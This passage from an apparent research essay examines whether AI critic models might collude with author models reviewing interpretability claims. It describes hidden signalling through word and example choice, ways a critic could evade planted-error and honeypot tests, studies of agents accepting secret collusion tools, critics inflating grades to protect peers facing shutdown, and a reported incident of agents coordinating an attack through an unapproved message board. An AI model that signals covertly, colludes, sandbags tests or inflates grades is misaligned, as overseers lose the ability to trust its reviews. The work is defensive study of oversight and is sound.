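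The effect depends largely on the teacher and student having the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction. That shift makes the model favour owls and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can predict those numbers better if it acquires the same shift, which also makes it favour owls. In a network with different weights, the same preference would have a different side effect on numbers, so training on the teacher's numbers doesn't teach the student to favour owls.

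Blank and colleagues tested both halves of this account. When they removed the shift from the teacher's activations but left the instruction in place, the student learned almost nothing about the animal. To test the second half, they gave Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B each its own version of a shift. The Qwen shift helped Qwen predict the numbers that a similarly biased Qwen had written, but the corresponding OLMo shift made OLMo worse at predicting those same numbers.

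Later work suggests the effect is more fragile than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training the student. LoRA saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. Subliminal learning appeared with medium-sized LoRA additions, weakened with very small or very large ones, and disappeared when all the weights were trained. Blank and colleagues also found it only with this kind of restricted training. The effect also depended on the system prompt. At the most effective setting, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model named wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt.

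Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, treat the phenomenon as more general. They demonstrated it on seven new tasks and rely on a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves a student with the same base towards the teacher. The two positions are compatible, because the theorem is about a tiny change in the weights, and after ordinary training the movement towards the teacher may still be too small to change behaviour.

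Earlier defences worked only if the developer knew which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues also address this problem, by training the same base model separately on several of the teacher's datasets and comparing the changes in the weights. The changes due to useful skills should vary from dataset to dataset, while those due to an inherited trait should stay nearly the same. Suppose the trait's contribution to four updates is 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a skill's is 8, 2, 2 and 4. The skill has the larger average, 4 against 1, but dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the trait and 0.67 for the skill, so the trait stands out. The developer can then amplify that direction in the weights and see what the model starts to talk about. The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find, and the published tests used only preferences for animals.

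All these students were trained on the teacher's text, but reading a report does not change a critic's weights. Blank and colleagues' comparison shows that a biased model leaves traces in its text that fit a copy of itself better than they fit another model. However, nobody has shown that a copy can recognise such traces while reading, let alone base a verdict on them. The results are a good reason not to train a critic on reports by an author with the same base model, but they are weaker evidence that such a critic can receive a signal during a review.

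### Who should rewrite the report

A developer who is worried about signals in the wording can have a trusted model, called a paraphraser, reword each report without changing its meaning before the critic sees it. The developer may want to use the author model or another copy of it as the paraphraser, because it understands the material best.

Gisler and colleagues' own experiment shows the problem with that choice. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They then trained other copies of GPT-4.1 nano on these paraphrases. Copies trained on paraphrases from a model told to love dolphins chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than copies trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. For eagles, the difference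 was 11 points. The effects for wolves and elephants were between 2 and 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

Insulting the animal made little difference. When the dolphin-loving model faithfully paraphrased sentences calling dolphins vicious and ugly, its students still came to prefer dolphins by 18 points. The trait was passed on through the choice of words, which the paraphraser supplies. These students were also trained on the text and had the same base as the paraphraser, so the result does not show that a model would be affected if it only read the text. But a paraphraser from the author's own model family would replace some of that family's habits of word choice with others, and a developer can avoid the question by choosing a paraphraser from a different family.

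A weaker, trusted paraphraser may change the meaning of what it rewrites. For example, it might turn the finding that ablating head 9.9 lowers the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16 into a claim that the head "produces" the name. A script can check that the rewrite keeps every number and component label, but not whether a changed verb alters the claim, so a person should compare a sample of the originals with their rewrites.

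The paraphraser should also be told to keep any contradictions in a report on an experiment, since a contradiction is often the most useful thing a reviewer could find. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, one of the rewrites that harmed reconstruction removed contradictory claims to make the text coherent. The person who relies on the finding should also read the rewritten version, since that is the one the critic approved.

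### Why three examples can carry ten bits

A paraphraser can change a report's wording, order and layout. It has to keep the evidence, and the author chose the evidence.

The room this leaves for a signal can be measured in bits. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, so a choice between two carries one bit. The author needs only one bit to tell the critic "pass this" instead of "review as usual". If a report's wording could carry 100 bits and a paraphraser removed 99 of them, the message could still get through.

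Now suppose that a researcher gives the author 20 example prompts, as Haklay and colleagues did, and the author shows three of them in its report. The number of possible sets is

(20 × 19 × 18) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,140

and log₂ 1,140 is about 10.2. If the order of the three is also free, there are 6,840 possibilities, or 12.7 bits. A paraphraser that sorts the examples into a standard order removes 2.6 of those bits and has to leave the other 10.

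The extra bits matter because a signal should rarely occur by accident. Take the earlier example of a critic that reads 1,000 wrong claims, normally misses 20% of them and is colluding to protect 10. If its only signal is a feature that half of all reports have by chance, it will also pass about 495 of the other 990 reports because they have that feature. Adding its ordinary misses on the rest, it passes about 604 wrong claims, and any developer who measures its miss rate will notice. If the signal is a particular set of three examples out of 1,140 possible sets, it will turn up by chance in fewer than one of the 990 reports on average. So reducing the number of bits a report can carry helps a developer even if she can't reduce it to zero. It helps less if the critic can also tell from a claim's subject whether to protect it.

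She can eliminate it for the examples by having a script draw three of the 20 prompts at random after the author has submitted its report, or print the results for all 20. The author then can't signal through its choice of examples.

The rule also catches ordinary overclaiming, as random passages did for head 2.6. If a claim holds on 14 of the 20 prompts, three drawn at random will include at least one failure 68% of the time.

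The choice of experiments is harder to take away from the author. Haklay and colleagues' agent made about 14 tool calls per component. If an author runs 14 experiments and describes five of them, it has 2,002 possible selections, enough to carry about 11 bits. Giving the critic the complete log removes that selection, but the log contains every prompt the author wrote, and freely written prompts can carry far more than 11 bits. Withholding the log, however, would handicap an honest critic. One compromise is to let the critic read the log but have it base its verdict on results from prompts that a script or a person has chosen. A stricter option is a blind replicator, which never reads the report.

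Numbers can also carry some signal. If a script copies measured values into the report, the author can't adjust the last digit, but it may still be able to choose which of several honest measurements to include. Rounding to the precision the claim needs removes some of that freedom with almost no downside.

### A fixed claim form

Instead of rewriting free text, a developer could ask the author to fill in a form. For head 2.6 it might look like this:

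| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Network and checkpoint | Pythia-160M, end of training | Script |
| Component | Head 2.6 | Script |
| Role, from a fixed list | Previous-token head | Author |
| Inputs covered, from a fixed list | Ordinary text | Author |
| Type of test, from a fixed list | Attention weights | Author |
| Result on prompts the author did not choose | 42% | Script |
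| Confidence | High, medium or low | Author |

If the lists offer five roles, four ranges of input, three types of test and three levels of confidence, the author can fill in the form in 180 ways, which is about 7.5 bits. A free-form report of 20 sentences, each with two natural wordings, could carry 20 bits in its wording alone. The form's 7.5 bits are also harder to misuse, because changing an entry changes the claim. An author that changed the role or the range of inputs to send a signal would often make a claim that the script's result contradicts.

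The form's main advantage may be that it controls what a report includes, apart from any effect on signals. The imagined report on head 2.6 didn't say which inputs its label covered, and a required field would have made the author specify them. The form would also have had no field for the remark in Haklay and colleagues' sample run that a head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense".

The form would also have no place for findings its designer did not foresee. Head 16.1 in the addition circuit, for example, mattered only when the researchers also ablated two other heads. If the form had only one field for the effect of ablation, the author would have to enter "none" for this head. A field for remarks solves this but allows free text again, so the developer could either have the paraphraser rewrite the remarks or send them only to the human reader.

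| Feature of the report | Paraphraser | Fixed form | Reviewer chooses the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Mostly removed | Removed, except in remarks | Unchanged |
| Order and layout | Removed if instructed | Removed | Unchanged |
| Choice of examples | Unchanged | Unchanged | Removed |
| Choice of experiments | Unchanged | Reduced | Reduced |
| Choice among measured figures | Unchanged | Reduced | Mostly removed |
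| The claim itself | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

For routine labels on attention heads, a form with results from randomly drawn prompts removes more of any hidden signal than paraphrasing does and has few drawbacks. Paraphrasing works better for unusual findings that need an explanation in prose.

### Testing the same critic on both versions

A developer can check whether the wording of reports affects her critic by giving it each report twice, once as written and once paraphrased. She should put each version in a new conversation as the user's material, so that self-attribution bias affects both equally. She doesn't need to know which claims are true, because she is only comparing verdicts. If the critic passes clearly more originals than paraphrases, something the paraphraser removed was helping the reports pass.

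A drop in the pass rate after paraphrasing may have an innocent cause. The rewrite may have lost a detail that supported the claim, or the original may have been clearer. An awkward rewrite might also make the critic respond as if it were being tested. A second critic with a different base model helps to separate these explanations. Suppose that the usual critic passes 150 of 200 originals and 130 of the rewrites, while the outside critic passes 146 and 128. The similar drops suggest that the rewrites are worse reports. If the outside critic had passed 146 and 144, lost detail would be a poor explanation for the usual critic's drop of 20, and the developer should find out which phrases made the difference.

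No published study appears to have run this test on interpretability reports. The closest evidence is Dingeto's, which used a reconstructor in place of the critic and found that a paraphrase kept 89% of the score. Paraphrasing will therefore probably lower the score somewhat even when there is no signal to remove.

The test is also poor at finding rare signals. Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 claims and changes its verdict on 10% of them at random when it reads a report a second time. About half of those 100 changes will go in each direction, and chance alone will typically leave a difference of around 10 between the two directions. If the critic was protecting 10 claims and paraphrasing made it reject 8 of them, the effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. Among the 50 claims that bear on how networks hide information, chance would typically leave a difference of only about 2, so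 8 extra rejections would be much easier to see. She should therefore run the paired test on the claims that a model might have a reason to protect, with several readings of each version.

A colluding critic that needs no signal will pass the paraphrase as readily as the original.

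## Whether models cover for one another without being told to

Paraphrasing cannot stop a critic that needs no signal to collude, so a developer also has to know how likely her critic is to collude unprompted. Experiments that order models to collude show that they can, but provide little evidence about what they do when nobody asks. Other experiments invite collusion by offering agents a secret alliance or telling them they already belong to one. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that give agents an ordinary task and a chance to favour one another, without suggesting that they should.

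### A private channel between cooperating agents

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared instructed and unprompted collusion in 19 models. Groups of agents divide up software jobs, schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings, talking for several rounds before they act. Every outcome has a known score, so the researchers can calculate how much better the group could have done.

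Let F be the group's score and x* the choices the group makes when it works normally. A coalition S of two or more agents is collusive by at least Δ if

F(x*) − F(x_S, x_others) ≥ Δ

where x_S is what the coalition chose and x_others is a fixed set of choices for everyone else. The definition measures a loss and says nothing about intent, so two agents that simply chose badly would also meet it.

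The researchers therefore also measured who benefited. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have got, given everyone else's choices, minus the reward it did get. The coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition's. If two partners have regrets of 1 and 3, averaging 2, and the four outsiders average 5, the advantage is 5 − 2 = 3. GPT-5.4 also read the conversations and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. On a sample of 36 transcripts, it agreed with the human consensus about as well as an individual human rater did.

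To test for unprompted collusion, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and described it in neutral terms in the prompt. In a second test, they also told the agents that they were in a secret coalition and should maximise its joint reward. They compared both tests with the same tasks run without a private channel.

| | Private channel only | Private channel and an order to collude |
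|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by a point or more | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues write in their abstract that most models show a propensity to collude when they have a secret channel. The first column only weakly supports this. If the channel had no effect, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and it would rise in 11 or more of the 19 models about a third of the time. The researchers' own test, in an appendix, also found no reliable change in what the agents did. Across all models, the advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The channel did reliably change what the agents said, raising the collusion rating by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

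Even the change in what the agents said may not be a sign of collusion. In the published example from the unprompted test, one agent claims a high-priority job that suits its skills and suggests that its partner take another to avoid duplicates, which is what the task requires. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk, as the researchers acknowledge.

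Some models may differ from the average. With 50 runs instead of 10, GPT-4.1 mini gained an advantage of 2.18 from the private channel (interval 0.07 to 4.30), but the researchers had picked it because it had already shown a large effect. Larger models tended to gain less than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a low advantage in all three environments, even when told to collude. Only six models ran in all three, and their results varied more in the harder environments, so the study provides little evidence about which kind of task encourages collusion.

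Orders to collude did not always work either. Kimi K2 agents planned together but then failed to choose the actions that would have benefited them, even when they could choose first. In the hospital, coalitions succeeded more often if they included the agent that controlled the supplies, and a critic has similar leverage because it gives the verdict.

### Offering agents an unfair tool

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether models accept an invitation to collude. Agents played either a bluffing card game or a game in which they gathered apples and had to keep a shared river clean. The researchers offered one agent a tool, either a private channel or strategic hints, and told it that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner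 also agreed.

Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. The researchers then changed the wording, with these results for the private channel:

| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral wording | Ethical concerns added | Concerns and penalties added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 81% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 95% | 51% |
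| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 62% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixtral-8×7B and two 70B Llama models | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Many of the models were probably working out what the game allowed rather than acting on a stable preference for cheating, which would not go from 100% to 0% when someone adds a remark about ethics. When the offer no longer said that the tool came from the game's designer, GPT-4.1 accepted the channel only 52% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B never did, though most of the other models hardly changed. When the prompt no longer told agents to maximise their points and survival, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%.

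The refusals, like the acceptances, depended on how the offer was worded. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the tool when the offer called it unfair but accepted it when the wording was neutral. Accepting the neutral offer is less damning, because the agent must work out for itself that private access harms the others. But an author model would not label its own report as misleading, so the neutral offer is closer to what a critic would face.

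The bluffing game also has a step that resembles a review, in which a player lays cards face down and says what they are, and only the next player may challenge the claim. Among the four small models that played full games, the allied players' challenge rate fell from 97.6% without a tool to 30.7% with the private channel. About 74% of their 1,869 private messages included a promise not to challenge the partner. These agents had already accepted an explicit offer of an alliance, and the game rewarded them for it.

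A refusal by the chosen partner was enough to prevent an alliance, as Drexler's argument predicts. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for 97% of the hints it accepted. Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active tool.

### Alliances among simulated reviewers

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to a critic's job, because its agents score other agents' work. Fifty agents acted as both authors and reviewers in a simulated conference that ran for ten rounds. The prompt told ten of them that they belonged to one of two informal alliances of five. A reviewer could report its honest score, lower a rival's score by two levels or give an ally the top score. Each dishonest score had a 1% chance of being audited, and an audit led to a two-round suspension.

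Alliance members gave their allies the top score in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the rules. This is unsurprising, since the prompt had told them about the alliance and listed the inflated score among their options. How they treated outsiders is more informative, because Li and colleagues could compare it with what a purely self-interested reviewer would do.

If a reviewer pushes a rival's accepted paper below the acceptance line, a rejected paper takes its place. If n rejected papers are equally likely to get the place and the reviewer wrote q of them, the reviewer's expected gain is q/n. In an alliance of k people who each wrote q rejected papers, a member who counts every member's success gains kq/n at the same risk. With 40 rejected papers and one paper each, that is 2.5% for a reviewer working alone and 12.5% for a member of a five-person alliance. An alliance with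 a joint goal therefore has a good reason to sabotage outsiders.

Li and colleagues removed that reason by telling members to count only their own papers. The table shows how often reviewers sabotaged a rival when they had the chance.

| Model | Members, joint goal | Outsiders | Members, own papers only | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75% | 12% | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 30% | 13% | 26% | 15% |

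Without the joint goal, 44% of the gap in sabotage between members and outsiders remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. A numerical agent that only calculated its payoff showed no such gap, sabotaging 14% of the time as a member and 17% as an outsider. Members also kept giving allies the top score about 95% of the time, although an ally's paper competes with their own.

Li and colleagues see this as in-group bias, which earlier researchers had also found in language models. It could also be role-play. The word "alliance" strongly hints at how a member should behave, and a model could follow the hint without having a preference about who wins. Either explanation is a reason for a developer not to tell her critic that it and the author are on the same team.

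### Lenient grades for an agent facing shutdown

Some models protect other models even when no prompt mentions an alliance. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication of work by Potter and colleagues, has a "critic agent" grade another agent without asking it to protect that agent. In one task, the other agent's financial results show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require the lowest grade, which leads to its shutdown. In another, the critic scores 20 outputs that the researchers designed to fall below the pass mark. The critic also sees a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, which indicates how well the two agents have worked together.

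In the five models tested, critics inflated the other agent's grades, and generally did so more when the relationship had been good. The replication measures grade inflation against a baseline, which should remove ordinary grading mistakes. It confirms the direction of the effect but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

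The replication then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The four models tested were about as lenient towards the human as they had been towards the agent. Loyalty to other models is therefore a poor explanation, and reluctance to cause someone harm is a better one. Whatever the reason, the false grade still misleads the person relying on it.

At least some models seem to know when they are breaking an instruction in order to protect a peer. In another of the replication's tests, 99% of Kimi K2.5's violations of this kind came with reasoning that recognised the conflict and justified the choice. More reasoning made such violations more common in Gemini 3 Flash and less common in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models protected peers less, though the decline was uneven.

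Yang notes in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* that models often protect one another without any explicit incentive. But the prompts in the replication do give the critic a cue, because they say what a low grade will do. Rejecting a claim about head 2.6 does not shut down a model, so this kind of leniency should matter less in an interpretability review. A developer can reduce it further by not telling the critic what happens to an author whose claims fail.

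### Coordination outside an experiment on collusion

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, using a message board that nobody had approved. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to understand how the program that scored their test worked.

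The incident is strong evidence that models can coordinate on a large scale without permission. A developer should not assume that an author model and a critic model are isolated just because they run in separate environments.

This case is much weaker evidence about reviewers. The agents were working on a common problem and could all benefit from learning how the scorer worked. An author and a critic have no such common interest unless developers reward them together. The agents also had a board where they could make plans, whereas a critic may see only the author's finished write-up. In an online discussion of the report, a reader quotes a passage about an agent that judged another agent's actions malicious and decided not to take part, but a critic would also have to object.

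### How far these results carry over to review

Prompts inflate some of the rates. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, an order to collude raised the number of models with clearly collusive conversations from 2 to 15, and the secret-tool results depended heavily on wording. But stronger language does not always have a stronger effect. When Nakamura and colleagues gave Kimi K2 agents several versions of the order, a simple one increased the coalition's advantage more than those that encouraged deception. Role-play is a less convincing explanation for the lenient grades, because the grading prompts assigned an ordinary evaluation task.

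A more serious problem is that, unlike in review, the prompts in the card game and the simulated conference give agents something to win by colluding. These experiments can show how a model behaves once it has a motive, but the worst-case argument also depends on the critic having a motive of its own. Only the private-channel test and the grading tasks do not supply one. There was no reliable change in behaviour in the private-channel test, and in the grading tasks models were lenient towards humans as well as other models.

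Low rates of collusion are also hard to interpret, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make their tasks realistic but did not measure whether models recognised them as tests. Larger models may have colluded less because they are better behaved or because they more often suspected a test.

### An experiment on interpretability critics

None of these experiments used reports about mechanisms. An experiment that did could start with pairs of reports that share the same experiments, figures and flaw but differ in subject. In the sensitive version, as in the earlier example, the report says a component responds to unusual wording when it actually signals lying. In the harmless version, the report mislabels a component that responds to the past tense in the same way. The researchers would also need accurate reports on both subjects. They would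 give the critic an ordinary reviewing prompt that mentions no alliance and no consequences for the author, and vary whether the author was a copy of the critic or a model from another company.

The likely explanations for a wrong pass predict different results. "Usual" below means the critic's pass rate for comparable harmless reports by the other company's model.

| Explanation | False claims that hide a sign of lying | True claims that reveal one | Harmless claims by a copy |
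|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability or a shared blind spot | Usual | Usual | Usual |
| Leniency towards copies | Higher if a copy wrote them | Higher if a copy wrote them | Higher |
| Collusion to keep lying hard to detect | Higher | Usual or lower | Usual |

The writer and critic could still share a blind spot specific to research on lying, so the researchers should also test whether the critic can identify the flaw. In a new conversation, they could show it only the experiment and ask which explanations the result rules out. If the critic explains the flaw equally well for both subjects but passes the flawed report more often when the report is about lying, a blind spot probably doesn't explain the difference.

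The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

false claims on each subject. If the critic passes 20% of the harmless ones and 30% of the sensitive ones, n is about 290. If it passes 21% of the sensitive ones, n is about 25,600, though comparing matched pairs would reduce both numbers. As with the paired test of paraphrases, the researchers should therefore concentrate on the claims that a model might want to protect. Finding no difference would count against collusion only to the extent that the critic believed the reports were real.

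## Whether planted errors and honeypot reports expose a colluding critic

Researchers can measure a critic's miss rate by planting known errors in reports and counting how many it fails to find. Medical journals tested human reviewers this way decades before anyone tried it on language models.

*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998) reports a study in which researchers altered a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two weaknesses. In a later *BMJ* trial, researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 errors per paper, or about 30%, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

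### What language models find

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini and to two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

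Pooling helped less than it would have if the systems had made independent mistakes. The nine model configurations that Litvak lists together caught 91 of the 100 errors. Given their individual miss rates, if their misses had been independent, all nine would have missed only about one error in 2,000. Some errors were harder than others, which would produce overlapping misses even in models that had learned quite different things.

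The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. The first version of the test had been too easy, and Litvak made it harder partly by deleting text. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the details of pre-registration and the statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion. A careful reviewer would have asked whether there were any unreported measures, but none of the systems did. This failure is a problem for review of mechanism claims, because the imagined report on head 2.6 also misleads its reader by leaving out ordinary text.

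Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, collected 74 papers from eight fields and ran the strongest models on 24 of them. Their best reviewer, GPT-5.5 reading one passage at a time while keeping a running summary, found 71.6% of the planted errors in those 24 papers, and six models together found 83.3%. The best reviewer found 85% of experimental errors, such as misinterpreted results or reversed causality, but only 47% of small changes to equations and numbers.

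Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *FLAWS*. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors that undermined a paper's main claims, then discarded any error that the same model could find in the altered paper. That left 713 errors. The best model, GPT-5, found 39.1% of them when it could name ten suspicious passages and 9.0% when it could name only one.

GPT-5 also found 31% of the errors it had inserted, although it had missed all of them in the earlier check. A single miss therefore doesn't show that a model can't detect an error. All five models did worse on the errors GPT-5 had inserted than on Gemini's. This may be because errors that a strong model misses are hard for other models too, but GPT-5 may also have written subtler errors.

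Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review*, took more care than most to check that a reviewer could detect each planted error. The evidence contradicting each one stayed in the paper. Two open-weight models, both weak by the standards of 2026, found 12.1% of the 145 errors, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check the paper. With the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed any of the reversed trends, such as a sentence claiming that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

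*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested twelve reviewers. The table below compares all five tests. For Alharbi, it gives the results with the ordinary prompt.

| Test | Material | Best reviewer found | Weakest reviewer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 errors, psychology | 71% | 30% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 papers, eight fields | 72% | 12% |
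| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 errors, astrophysics | 71% | 1% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 errors, machine learning | 81% | 2% |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 errors, machine learning | 39% | 20% |
| Alharbi | 145 errors, machine learning | 18% | 6% |

These percentages depend on how hard the researchers made the errors to catch, so a developer can't assume that a good critic would catch 71% of real mistakes. Planted errors are more useful for comparing one critic's results under different conditions.

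The prompt is one of those conditions. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the astrophysics papers with a one-sentence request for a referee report, and it found 29% of the errors. With detailed instructions, it found 61%. The agent had the same tools both times, but it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers when given detailed instructions and none when given the short request. A developer should therefore test a critic with the same prompt and tools it uses for real reviews. Otherwise, a poor test prompt may make a capable critic look incapable, or a good one may hide a lack of ability that would show in real reviews.

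### False alarms

A critic that rejected every claim would never miss an error, so a developer also has to test it on sound reports. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues have only indirect evidence, from a review tool they put online. Its users voted down 283 comments, and a language model classified 109 of these as false alarms. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so we can infer little about the rest.

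Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by giving each reviewer an unaltered copy of every paper. Language models and scripts checked the reviewer's objections. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of each reviewer's objections were clearly false, except for two small open-weight models. In machine learning, 23% were clearly false for one of the large models. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections.

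These rates are per objection, not per paper. Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewer, Skepthical, raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. About three were clearly false, and the others were real problems or matters of judgement. A critic like this has a very low false-alarm rate, but it might still reject all 15 papers if a single objection were enough to reject one.

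A developer who uses a critic to pass or reject claims needs to know what share of sound claims the critic rejects. Suppose the critic reviews 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 30% of the sound ones. It then rejects 18 wrong claims and 24 sound ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes.

### Planting errors in a mechanism claim

None of these tests used claims about mechanisms, and Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately did not test for missing controls because such omissions are hard to score. A developer can adapt the method to interpretability. The table shows how she might alter a report like the one on head 9.9, in which the agent concluded that the head identifies human recipients.

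| Planted error | Change to the report | What an honest critic could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | Exchange the head's description with that of a head that suppresses the giver's name | The attention results don't fit the description |
| Reversed ablation result | Write that ablating the head makes the right name more likely | The reported figures show a drop of 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Deleted control | Remove the tests with companies and planets, but keep the claim that the head responds only to people | No experiment supports the word "only" |
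| Prompts too narrow | Remove the tests with other verbs and word orders, and claim that the label holds for any sentence | Every example has the same form |

Swapping roles or reversing a result makes the report contradict itself, which the critic can find by comparing its parts. Deleting a control or narrowing the prompts creates no such contradiction, so the critic has to think of the missing experiment. Litvak's results suggest that critics will miss these omissions more often, so the developer should record a separate miss rate for them.

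Deleting a control makes a claim unsupported but not necessarily false, since the head might in fact respond only to people. The developer can plant a claim that is certainly false by using circuits whose workings are already known, such as the compiled ones in Khan and colleagues' benchmark. She can write a claim that contradicts the program the circuit was compiled from, then remove the experiment that would have revealed the contradiction.

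A famous circuit would be a poor place to plant an error because the critic may catch it from memory. For example, a critic that has memorised the published IOI circuit might correct a swapped role there and miss the same error in a new circuit. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, single models found many more of the incorrect citations in machine learning than in astrophysics, partly because general knowledge of the field was enough to spot 14 of the 45 in machine learning but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics.

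Nguyen and colleagues warn that a language model may insert the kinds of mistakes that other language models easily notice, which would make reviewers look better than they are. The developer could therefore have people write some of the errors and several different models write the rest. She can also collect claims by the author model that a rerun showed to be wrong, since these are closer to what the critic will face.

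Someone then has to check that the planted errors are really wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues examined a sample of 40, they judged only 33 to be clearly valid. Suppose 10% of the planted errors are in fact correct statements, and the critic rightly passes them all. If the critic misses 30% of the real errors, its measured miss rate will be 0.9 × 30% + 10% = 37%, and the developer will think it misses more errors than it does.

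### Why a loyal critic can pass the test

Planted errors measure how well a critic can find mistakes, but a colluding critic may be very good at finding them. If it colludes only with the author model, it has no reason to overlook a mistake in a report from another source. It would lose nothing by catching such mistakes, and doing so would earn the developer's trust.

Planting the error in one of the author's own reports only partly solves this. A critic that protects the author from all criticism might pass the error. But a critic that colludes to keep developers from learning how to detect lying gains nothing by passing an error about the past tense, whoever wrote the report. It would reject the error as an honest critic would, so its miss rate would look normal.

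A colluding critic might also miss some planted errors deliberately, so that when it later approved the writer's flawed reports, it would seem weak rather than dishonest. This would be risky, since the developer might replace it with a better critic, but she can't assume that a critic with a high miss rate is honest but weak.

A researcher can learn something about the critic's loyalty by comparing how often it misses errors in reports that are identical except for their apparent author. Alharbi tested the effect of prestige in a similar way, attributing the same papers to famous universities, invented small institutions or nobody. The attribution made no difference to the scores or the number of errors the models found. But the models had no obvious stake in a famous university's success, so the result doesn't show how a critic would treat a copy of itself.

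### Honeypot reports

A honeypot report is an entire report that the developer builds around a false claim and makes look like the author's real work. It gives the critic an incentive to collude. The claim must therefore be one that a model might try to make its human reader believe, such as the earlier example's claim that a component responds to unusual wording when it actually signals lying.

The easiest way to make a report with a planted error is to edit a genuine one. Suppose the author has correctly reported that a component signals lying, and the developer has confirmed this by rerunning the experiments with her own prompts. She changes the conclusion to "responds to unusual wording" and removes the experiment that distinguished between the two explanations. The rest of the report remains the author's work. She must also remove the experiment from the log, or the critic will see that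 the log and the report don't match.

A honeypot written by the author would have a more natural style, but an untrusted author would then know about the test and might warn the critic. A different model could imitate the author, but the critic might notice.

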